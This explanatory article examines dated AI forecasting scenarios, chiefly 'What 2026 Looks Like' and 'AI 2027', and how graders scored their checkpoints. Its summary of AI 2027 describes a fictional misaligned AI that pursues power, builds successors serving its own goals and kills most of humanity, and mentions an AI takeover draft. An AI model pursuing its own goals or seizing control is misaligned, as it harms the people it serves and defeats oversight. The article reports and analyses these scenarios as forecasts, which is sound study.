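# Dated checkpoints in published AI scenarios and how they were graded

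## What a dated AI scenario is, and the two main examples

A dated AI scenario is a written account of how AI will develop that assigns events, or levels of ability, to particular years, quarters or months. The two best known are "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, and "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Because the claims carry dates, anyone can check them afterwards, and quite a few people have done so, including the authors.

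For example, a footnote in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecast that by mid-2025 coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out programming jobs of many steps on their own, would score 85% on a test called SWE-bench Verified, up from 72%. The test consists of real problems that people had reported in Python software, and the score is the share that the AI fixes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, reports that the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with the forecast gain of 13.

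"Mid 2025" could mean June, but one of the co-authors explained in a comment under *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) that the figures referred to the end of each period, in this case the end of August. There is also some doubt about the score. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), has Opus 4.1 at 80% that August, which would halve the miss, though both scores are below 85%.

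### Checkpoints, signposts and probabilities

The 85% figure is a checkpoint, a claim in a dated scenario that readers can compare with what had happened by its date. Grading means making that comparison after the date has passed and recording a verdict or a score. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were so specific partly because concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right".

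An undated signpost is an event that someone names as a sign that something is coming, without saying when it should occur. OpenAI's "High" level for biological capability and Anthropic's "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) are examples. Both describe abilities that call for stricter safeguards once a model has or may have them, and neither company attached a year. The AI Futures Project notes that both companies have since moved models up to those levels. Nobody can say whether that happened early or late, because there was no schedule.

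Whole stories can lack dates too. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo describes the "tales of doom" by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as helpful to many readers but short on detail, with no dates or durations and hardly any numbers.

A checkpoint also differs from a single probability forecast, such as "a 40% chance that X happens by date Y". If X hasn't happened by Y, that forecast wasn't necessarily a bad one. To judge the forecaster, you have to check whether about 40% of the many events they gave a 40% chance came true. A checkpoint is stated without a probability, so it can be wrong on its own, and if it gives a number, you can also measure how far off it was and in which direction.

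A dated checkpoint doesn't show how sure its author was. The AI 2027 team published a checkpoint and a probability forecast for the same event in the same month. In the scenario, an AI that outperforms the best human engineers at coding arrives in March 2027. The supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), reports that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's five authors, gave 2030 as his median year, meaning he thought the event 50% likely to have happened by then. His 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. If March 2027 passes without such an AI, the checkpoint will have missed, but that outcome will be consistent with Lifland's forecast.

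The claims in a scenario also depend on one another, unlike separate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which participants predicted scores on five tests, and their median prediction for SWE-bench Verified was 88%. That prediction is also dated, but nothing else depends on it. In AI 2027, better coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better agents, so slow progress in coding is a reason to expect the events in later chapters to happen later than the scenario says.

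### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, while he was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety research nonprofit. He wrote it for the Vignettes Workshop, which he organised with Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Kokotajlo (2021) had announced in June that participants would write plausible short histories of the future, read each other's, criticise the implausible parts and revise. He gave "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as an example of an objection.

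*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes 2022 to 2026 year by year. It starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model of 2020. In 2022 the big companies replace it with models that also learn from images, and chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic. In 2023 the hype is "insane", and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Then the models stop growing for a while, the hype fades, and the United States and China fight over computer chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025 an AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts, and developers get better answers by letting their models run for longer. By 2026 AI assistants are doing useful paid work, but world economic growth has not sped up.

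Much of the essay is about politics. In the 2026 entry, the internet is split into territories, each with its own censorship and its own AI-tuned propaganda. The claims vary widely in how exact they are. A grader has considerable freedom in judging "The hype begins to fade", but much less in judging the claim that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

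Kokotajlo meant to continue the story to some kind of end, but stopped at 2026. Four years later, introducing *AI 2027* on LessWrong, he wrote that he had "chickened out". He also called the earlier essay his most popular post. The forum's page for the workshop, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, lists the essay at 596 points, the forum's tally of readers' votes.

The essay is known mainly because Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside the field had talked to a language model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander said that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander is not a neutral judge, having co-written the sequel that the post launched. But OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay appeared, and Alexander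 suggests that its staff had noticed the same thing. Kokotajlo left the company in a public split in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

### "AI 2027"

The sequel, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, came out on 3 April 2025. Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Larsen had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Lifland described the division of labour in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision. Larsen joined in the middle of that year, Dean forecast computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. On the scenario's own site, Kokotajlo and colleagues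 credit Alexander with the fun parts and themselves with the boring ones.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025, but by early 2026 they speed up the company's research on algorithms by 50%. China's government commits to AI in mid-2026 and pools the country's researchers. In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies them has the AI. Coding becomes fully automatic in March 2027. By December the company has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

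Before that point the scenario splits. Researchers find signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has its own goals instead of the ones its makers intended. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company continues, the AI builds successors that serve its goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to move to a safer way of building AI. This works, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

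Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings because they wanted to show what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. They think the slowdown branch needs a lot of luck, which matters when reading it as a prediction.

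AI 2027 reached far more people than the 2021 essay. Lifland said the attention it got was around the 90th percentile of what the team had expected. Kokotajlo's reputation, Alexander's readership and a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, all helped. Lifland also credits the story format, since a story feels more real than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it.

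Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected all this to happen in 2027. That was their modal year, the single most likely one, but their medians were later. The median falls later than the mode when a forecaster thinks an event could take much longer than expected but could not come much sooner. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the story's dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing them would have been annoying.

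### The measures and milestones

A few technical terms come up constantly in the forecasts around AI 2027 and in the gradings.

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the measure. Lifland and Jurkovic used 15 minutes as the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which means it completes about four in five programming tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

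Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, call it the "AI R&D progress multiplier". If a company gets as much done in one week with AI as in five weeks without it, the uplift is 5. The number depends on which work is measured. They guessed that an AI able to do all of a company's coding would make coding about 100 times faster but AI research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for them to finish.

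That coding AI is the Superhuman Coder (SC), the main milestone of the April 2025 forecasts. A company has an SC when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers, for example, would be able to run 3,000 agents, each doing in a day the coding that takes its best engineer a month.

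The AI Futures Project moved to a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), in its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a leading AI company has reached AC when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Besides coding, research requires judging which experiments deserve computer time and what the results mean, a skill called research taste. An SC writes the code for experiments that a scientist requests, while a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has research taste and can choose the experiments itself. Roughly, a company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

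Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the idea beyond AI research. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the same system could stand in for a leading tax lawyer and a leading chemist working on paper. The AI Futures Project's more concrete test is whether TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. The project uses AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term with many rival definitions) to mean roughly the same thing.

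Takeoff is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. In AI 2027 it lasts nine months, from March to December 2027. In their supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland were much less sure of this timing. If takeoff also started in March 2027 and the computing power used for training did not grow, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, and their 80% range ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

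## How a year-by-year scenario is written, and what its dates commit the author to

Kokotajlo wrote both scenarios forwards, one period at a time. His procedure in *What 2026 looks like* was to write a history of 2022, "condition on it" (treat it as if it had happened), write 2023, and repeat. He wanted to avoid the usual way of writing a story, which is to choose an ending and arrange events to reach it.

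Because each year starts from the one before, an early guess affects everything after it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, for example, the useful AI assistants of 2026 run on technology that developers built in 2025 to play Diplomacy. Kokotajlo said he had to make a lot of it up. At several points the next step seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of a better one and moved on.

Other parts came from extending trends. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had published projections of how fast the cost of training AI would fall. Kokotajlo started from these and supposed that between 2020 and 2025, better methods would cut the computation needed for a large model tenfold and the price of computation would also fall tenfold. Together these cut the cost a hundredfold, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million in 2025. He assumed somewhat faster progress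 than Cotra did and slightly less willingness to spend. In a December 2022 review of his own essay, he called the trends the skeleton of the story and the events the flesh.

In the same review he said that the trends implied more than he had published. In 2021 his median for AGI was about 2029, and in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter, AI takes over. He had noticed that readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more found the essay about right. He thought they had missed that the events of his 2026, if they happened, would be strong evidence that far bigger changes were close. Readers could therefore agree with every checkpoint without realising what he was forecasting.

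In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Kokotajlo told Collier (2026) that the method for AI 2027 was very similar to the one he had used for his earlier predictions about 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and they arrived at the "race" ending.

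The team wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards because it wanted a more hopeful outcome. This is fairly close to writing a story backwards from its ending, which Kokotajlo warned about in 2021, and is another reason to give that branch less weight as a prediction.

### Where the wargames and forecasts came in

The team also ran wargames, which it calls tabletop exercises. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Past players have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The scenario's front page mentions about 25 exercises, and AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mentions over 30.

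The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose that date because it is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thought governments were unlikely to intervene strongly before then, and that no company's security would probably be good enough to stop China. After that the games diverge. In some the government never realizes what is happening, in some Taiwan is invaded, and a few end in a world war. So the wargames mostly shaped the later chapters, which nobody can grade yet.

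The numerical forecasts in the supplements played a bigger part in the earlier chapters. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the AXRP episode from August 2026, Filan asked Lifland whether the story illustrated the forecasts, and Lifland said it depended on the forecast. The team did most of the work on computing power early and copied the results into the story, where the numbers were easy to adjust. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story.

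The team later forecast when coding would be fully automated and how fast things would move afterwards. By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. According to Lifland, these forecasts mainly served to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did help set the gaps between milestones.

The team calculated those gaps by estimating how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from the new AI, then dividing by how many times faster the AI makes research. Lifland gave a rough example from memory. If people would need three years to get from a Superhuman Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the coder makes research five times faster, the step takes three-fifths of a year, or about seven months. The result depends heavily on the human-only time, which Lifland considers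 the weakest part of the method because it is hard to know how to estimate it.

An outside forecasting group, FutureSearch, made its own forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. The team also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's minds enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

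### Which parts were best guesses

Lifland told Filan that the team tried to write what it thought most likely for the most important points, including the rough timing, the government getting involved, and the AI turning out to be misaligned. But a story also needs details, and the team didn't believe all of them.

In the story, the AI comes to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power and resources. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of maybe 10% or 20%. He also wasn't confident about which safety techniques the company would try when, and regarded those passages as examples of what could plausibly happen. The team also didn't think much about why the AI waits until 2030 to kill people. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%.

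The scenario has a single leading company, with rivals three to nine months behind. That was a reasonable guess in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. By the time of publication the race looked closer, but changing the number of companies would have affected the whole story, so the authors left it. Lifland now thinks they could have seen this coming.

This account is useful for a grader, since missing a detail that the author thought 15% likely is not much of a failure. But Lifland gave it months after publication, when the story's first checkpoints had already come due, and the main text doesn't separate firm guesses from filler. An author who can sort the claims afterwards could be tempted to label the misses as filler.

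Lifland also described a problem with always choosing the most likely event. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something really wild happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include a wild event. But over the story's 33 months, from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%, so a story without any is probably wrong. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, even though critics could easily have attacked any particular one.

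### How many claims should come true

If a scenario contains 16 independent claims and its author correctly judges each to be 80% likely, the expected number of hits is 16 × 0.8 = 12.8, or about 13. The chance that all 16 come true is 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, so even an author with perfectly accurate probabilities would get every claim right in only about one of 35 such scenarios.

Three misses out of 16 would be normal for this author. Eight or more would be a bad sign, since that would happen less than 1% of the time. The scenario shouldn't be judged by whether the whole story comes true, and a single miss is weak evidence against it.

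In real scenarios, the claims depend on one another. This doesn't change the expected number of hits, which is still 12.8, but it makes extreme results more common. If the 16 claims were either all right or all wrong, there would be an 80% chance of a perfect score and a 20% chance of zero. Actual scenarios fall between that case and independence, so counting every miss as a separate mistake would be a bit unfair.

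Because checkpoints come without probabilities, a grader can count 13 hits out of 16 but can't say whether that is better or worse than the author should have expected.

### Why write a story, and the case against

Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted predictions. He told Collier that stories should accompany ordinary forecasting, not replace it, and gave several reasons for writing them.

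Writing out a possibility in detail can change your mind about it. Something that sounded crazy may turn out to consist of sensible steps, or something that sounded reasonable may have plot holes you can't fix. Scenarios can also help people who argue in abstractions, such as "fast" or "slow" takeoff. These people often talk past each other, and would find it easier to see where they disagree if each of them pointed to a story.

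Writing a scenario as a story can also raise questions its author had not considered. While writing the 2026 chapter in 2021, Kokotajlo had to work out what would happen when millions of people asked chatbots about their feelings. He reasoned that companies would train away embarrassing or inconsistent answers, so the chatbots would settle on a consistent account of themselves, shaped by what users and companies rewarded. He called this "chatbot class consciousness" and said he thought of the question only because the story had reached that point.

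The main objection is that detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone, but people often judge that they are. In one experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 142 students read about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

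Some psychologists think the Linda result partly reflects what people take the word "probable" to mean. Tversky and Kahneman found that fewer people made the error when they had to choose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10, but 56% still did. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version that used a rating scale.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on forecasting are closer to AI scenarios than their other experiments. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983, and each student saw only one version of a question. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

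Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this lesson to futurists and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

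I think it matters what exactly went wrong in these cases.

 

The two groups' answers contradict each other, but we can't tell from that which group was wrong. The students who estimated the plain flood may not have thought of an earthquake. If so, their 2.2% was too low and the extra detail helped. Kokotajlo similarly claims that a story can show an outcome to be more plausible than expected. Someone who reads AI 2027 and raises their estimate of an AI takeover in general may be correcting an oversight. But if they now think a takeover like the one in the story is more likely than a takeover by any route, they have made the Linda mistake.

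Tversky and Kahneman raised a second problem, which is harder to answer. Scenarios bias people towards outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps and against outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A story can follow only one path, so it is easy to forget the others. A schedule for AI can slip because chips run short, investors lose patience or research gets harder, even if each of these looks unlikely. If ten independent obstacles each had a 7% chance of causing a delay, the chance of at least one delay would be 52%.

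### The most likely year and the median year

Because of delays like these, the probability curve for an arrival date has an early peak and a long tail of later dates. An author can therefore honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking that the event will probably happen later.

As an illustration rather than anyone's actual forecast, the waiting time for some milestone after April 2025 could be lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 4 years and a spread (sigma) of 0.7. There would then be about a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 2 and 8 years, and the median date would be April 2029. A lognormal curve peaks at the median multiplied by e^(−sigma²). In this example, that is 4 × e^(−0.49), or about 2.45 years, which puts the peak in September 2027.

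| Year of arrival | Probability on the illustrative curve |
|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 1% |
| 2026 | 11% |
| 2027 | 18% |
| 2028 | 17% |
| 2029 | 13% |
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2031 or later | 30% |

2027 is the most likely year, but only by a small margin, and there is an 82% chance that the milestone arrives in some other year. If 2027 ended without it, that would count little against a forecaster who held this curve, since they gave that outcome a 70% chance.

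When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo and Lifland both had median dates for AGI later than 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of forecasting work by Lifland and Jurkovic. Lifland's was 2031. Even so, Lifland told Filan that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

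In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that fast. On the illustrative curve, the chance that the milestone has arrived by the peak is 24%, which is close to his figure. The project later admitted that it hadn't displayed the medians prominently, and some newspapers reported that the authors had been confident about 2027. The authors have since changed their medians several times.

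### What the authors promised

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented AI 2027 as a forecast, not a recommendation. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they wrote. They called the scenario their best guess and offered to bet with people who disagreed.

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess, but also as "one of many possible futures", and calls the attempt "an impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. These descriptions are compatible, because a best guess about a very uncertain subject will probably be wrong in many places and can still be more accurate than the alternatives.

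Kokotajlo had proposed a test along those lines in 2021. He fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his essay, and said that anyone who later held this against him should present a scenario of their own from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is reasonable, because vague forecasts contain fewer claims that can turn out wrong, but it is also convenient for him, since hardly anyone had written such a scenario.

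The AI 2027 team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland told Filan that the entries weren't as exciting as the team had hoped. With few alternatives to compare, graders have mostly compared the scenarios with events. They can check each claim separately or estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario's timeline. Under the second method, if something the scenario places 12 months after publication takes 16 months, the pace multiplier is 0.75. In their Q2.5 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues put the overall multiplier for AI 2027 at about 0.7 to 0.9.

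## Marking claim by claim: the 2021 essay on 2022 to 2026

Nearly all the dates in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay have now passed, so graders can check it claim by claim. Spicer (2025) did this in February 2025 for the entries on 2022, 2023 and 2024, and posted the results on LessWrong as *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. Jonny Spicer works at Sage, which builds forecasting tools. Kokotajlo went through the whole essay himself in his 2026 interview with Collier, when much of that year was still to come.

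### How the marking works

Spicer read the essay and wrote down anything that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction. He often kept Kokotajlo's words and added only the date, so "The hype is building" became a claim that the hype was building in 2022. He then gave each claim two marks.

The correctness mark is 0 for a claim that was clearly wrong, 1 for an ambiguous claim or a near miss, and 2 for one that was clearly right. The difficulty mark, from 1 to 5, measures how hard the claim was to make at the time. A claim gets 1 if people generally knew it already, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed existing trends, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if it was prescient with no trend to go on. Multiplying the two marks gives a score from 0 to 10, which Spicer calls "smartness".

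The rubric comes from Arb Research, a small research group. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked Arb to find out how accurate past futurists had been. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb marked only their nonfiction. It took about eight weeks to collect and score hundreds of predictions, and it offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

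For example, in a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that by then AI would "be flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". Arb gave this claim 1 for correctness, with the note "Not right but not totally wrong", and 3 for difficulty, which multiply to 3 out of 10, or 0.3. Arb then multiplied the score by the logarithm of the number of years ahead, so that long-range claims counted for more. For 33 years that is about 1.52, which raises the score to 0.46. Arb also multiplied by a weight for the subject, which was 1 for claims about what technology could do, 0.66 for claims involving the economy and 0.33 for claims involving culture. Clarke's claim was purely about technology, so the score stayed at 0.46.

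Spicer left out both adjustments. If he had kept the time adjustment, every claim Kokotajlo made in 2021 about 2022 would have scored zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

In his essay, Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations. Spicer first compared this with DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about 3.5×10²⁴ operations, a fourteenth of the forecast. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3×10²⁵ that year, which made it a better comparison for a claim about the largest run. Spicer agreed and changed the spreadsheet. The forecast was about 1.7 times the Grok-2 figure, which is close for a number written three years ahead, and Spicer lists it among the essay's most impressive predictions. Under the same scoring method, with 2 for correctness and, say, 4 for difficulty, it would score 8 out of 10.

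Oddly, this system gives a near miss on a prescient claim 5, but a clear hit on something experts already agreed on only 4. The difficulty mark also requires someone who knows what has happened since to judge how a claim would have looked years ago. Karnofsky and Arb disagreed about the difficulty of Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb lowered the mark to 3, although Karnofsky thought the prediction more impressive than any of Clarke's dated technology claims that kept a 4.

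The result also depends on how the marker divides the text into claims. Clarke wrote one sentence listing the jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do by 2019. Arb split it into five claims and gave 2 points each for crime fighters, construction workers, undersea explorers and nuclear plant inspectors, and 0 for "cybernetic companions", for a total of 8 out of 10. A marker who treated the sentence as a single claim would probably have given it 1 out of 2.

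### The scores for 2022 to 2024

These are Spicer's verdicts as of February 2025.

| Entry | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The totals row here is recalculated because the one Spicer printed has 19 right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong out of 35, and those figures add up to only 33. A commenter noticed the problem and suggested a total of 37, which is also wrong. Elsewhere in the post, Spicer says he recorded 33 predictions and later found two he had missed. Perhaps he added those two to the yearly rows and forgot to update the totals, though he doesn't say so.

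Spicer gives the average correctness as 1.43 out of 2, but the marks in the table average (19 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 35, or 1.34. He changed several marks after showing his first version to Lifland, so the average and the table may come from different versions. The difference is too small to affect the overall assessment.

For comparison, Asimov's average in Arb's study was 0.82. Spicer called this comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov's predictions looked an average of 36 years ahead and Kokotajlo's looked one to three. Spicer gives average smartness scores of 3.37 for Kokotajlo and 2.50 for Asimov. Dividing smartness by correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by their correctness marks, which is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. By these marks, Kokotajlo was right more often, but his claims were somewhat easier to predict, which is another reason not to make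 too much of the comparison.

Spicer acknowledged that his marking was rough. He spent about an hour on it, under two minutes per claim, relying mostly on intuition and doing a quick search when he was particularly unsure. Nobody else marked the claims independently. Lifland looked at the results but didn't check every mark carefully and doesn't endorse them all. He was also writing AI 2027 with Kokotajlo at the time.

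Still, some results don't depend much on individual marks. More than half the claims came out right, and every claim Spicer marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, meaning it went beyond what experts already agreed on. Spicer also thought the essay had the overall pace of progress about right.

The decline from 78% to 44% could be because the later claims were further in the future, because more of them were about politics, or both. The entries for 2022 and 2023 are almost entirely about models, apps and investment, and the long passages on propaganda and censorship begin in 2024. The yearly totals can't separate the two effects.

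The date of the marking also matters. In a December 2022 comment, Kokotajlo conceded that his entry for 2022 had been too optimistic, since he had expected that month's public models to be somewhat better than they were. He had also felt mildly bad about building the story around chatbots, until he saw how people received ChatGPT. By February 2025, Spicer's impression was that the essay had been too pessimistic about AI's capabilities.

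### Using an AI model as the marker

An hour is a short time to spend on one essay, but marking many authors' work this way would be slow, so Spicer also tested whether an AI model could do it. He used o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released shortly before. He gave it the essay in pieces and asked it to list the predictions, then showed it the list and asked for more.

Spicer had found 33 predictions himself. The model listed 29, and he accepted 23 of them, including two that he had missed. One of the two was Kokotajlo's prediction, in a sentence containing the word "predict", that the chatbot market would grow faster than 30% a year.

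The model also made some bad mistakes. It sometimes combined several predictions into one. It assigned the year 2030 to a claim about Taiwan that belongs to the 2024 entry, and it marked a claim about 2030 as if the date had passed. It missed some claims, including Kokotajlo's statement that the AIs of 2024 wouldn't deceive people in any clever way.

o3-mini's marks were poor. Spicer had it mark only the claims about 2022 and 2023, because its training data ended in October 2023. Its correctness marks differed from his by 0.75 on average, where the largest possible difference is 2. He had marked 12 of the 19 claims for those years as right, 5 as partly right and 2 as wrong. A marker who called every claim right would have differed from him by an average of 0.47, and one who called every claim partly right by 0.74. So o3-mini did about as well as a marker who always chose the middle option,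 assuming it marked roughly the same 19 claims. Its difficulty marks differed from his by an average of 0.83 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A previous trial had gone better. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried OpenAI models on a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already marked. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same correctness mark as Arb. But the number of predictions that one model, GPT-4o, found in the article varied from 6 to 17 between runs, which matters because the average depends on how many claims there are.

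o3-mini was at a disadvantage in the trial because it had no web search, while Spicer looked some things up. He thought that missing information explained many of the disagreements. The model is also nearly two years old, so its errors are a poor guide to how well current models would do. Spicer also treated one person's quick marks as the correct answers, a problem that would remain with a newer model. Without a second human marker, there is no way to know how much of the 0.75 came from the model's errors.

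### The main verdicts for 2023 and 2024

Spicer ranked Kokotajlo's claim about revenue among the three most impressive. For 2023, Kokotajlo wrote that revenue would be high enough to recoup training costs "within a year or so", with the largest models costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Collier puts OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2023 at over $2 billion a year, enough to cover a $500 million training run in about three months. The claim was only about training costs, not about whether a company would make a profit after paying its staff and running the models for users.

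The third claim on Spicer's list was that nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" in 2024 than in 2023. Collier counted the same claim as a miss. She said companies had shifted somewhat towards efficiency but had still trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed. Neither grader had a definition of "substantially".

There was a similar disagreement over Kokotajlo's prediction that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 because most people who wanted a chatbot would already be using one. Spicer thought this was one of the two least accurate predictions, but a commenter under his post thought it was exactly right. "Hype" could refer to press coverage, share prices or what people in the industry say to one another. The claim that chatbots would run out of new users is easier to test, but neither Spicer nor the commenter gave user numbers.

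The other prediction Spicer thought was furthest off was that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built lots of new factories. According to Wikipedia, seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024. Spicer found that only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. Collier said the shortage had got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo accepts that he overestimated how quickly companies could build factories, but says his predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were. That seems fair for "lots of new fabs", but less so for the shortage, because no numbers are needed to see that it got worse instead of easing.

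Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had also predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon and had underestimated how many people would use AI. In the essay, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he said the real number was already in the billions.

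Kokotajlo also wrote that by 2024 the United States and China would be in a full-on battle over chips, with export controls and tariffs. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, earlier than the essay's date, and Alexander listed this in Astral Codex Ten as one of the things the essay got wrong. But Kokotajlo wrote that the two countries were in a chip battle "now", which doesn't say when it began. They were in one in 2024, so a lenient marker could give the claim full marks. Many claims in a year-by-year story are ambiguous in this way, because the author puts them in the year where they fit the narrative, and the reader has to guess whether the year is part of the prediction.

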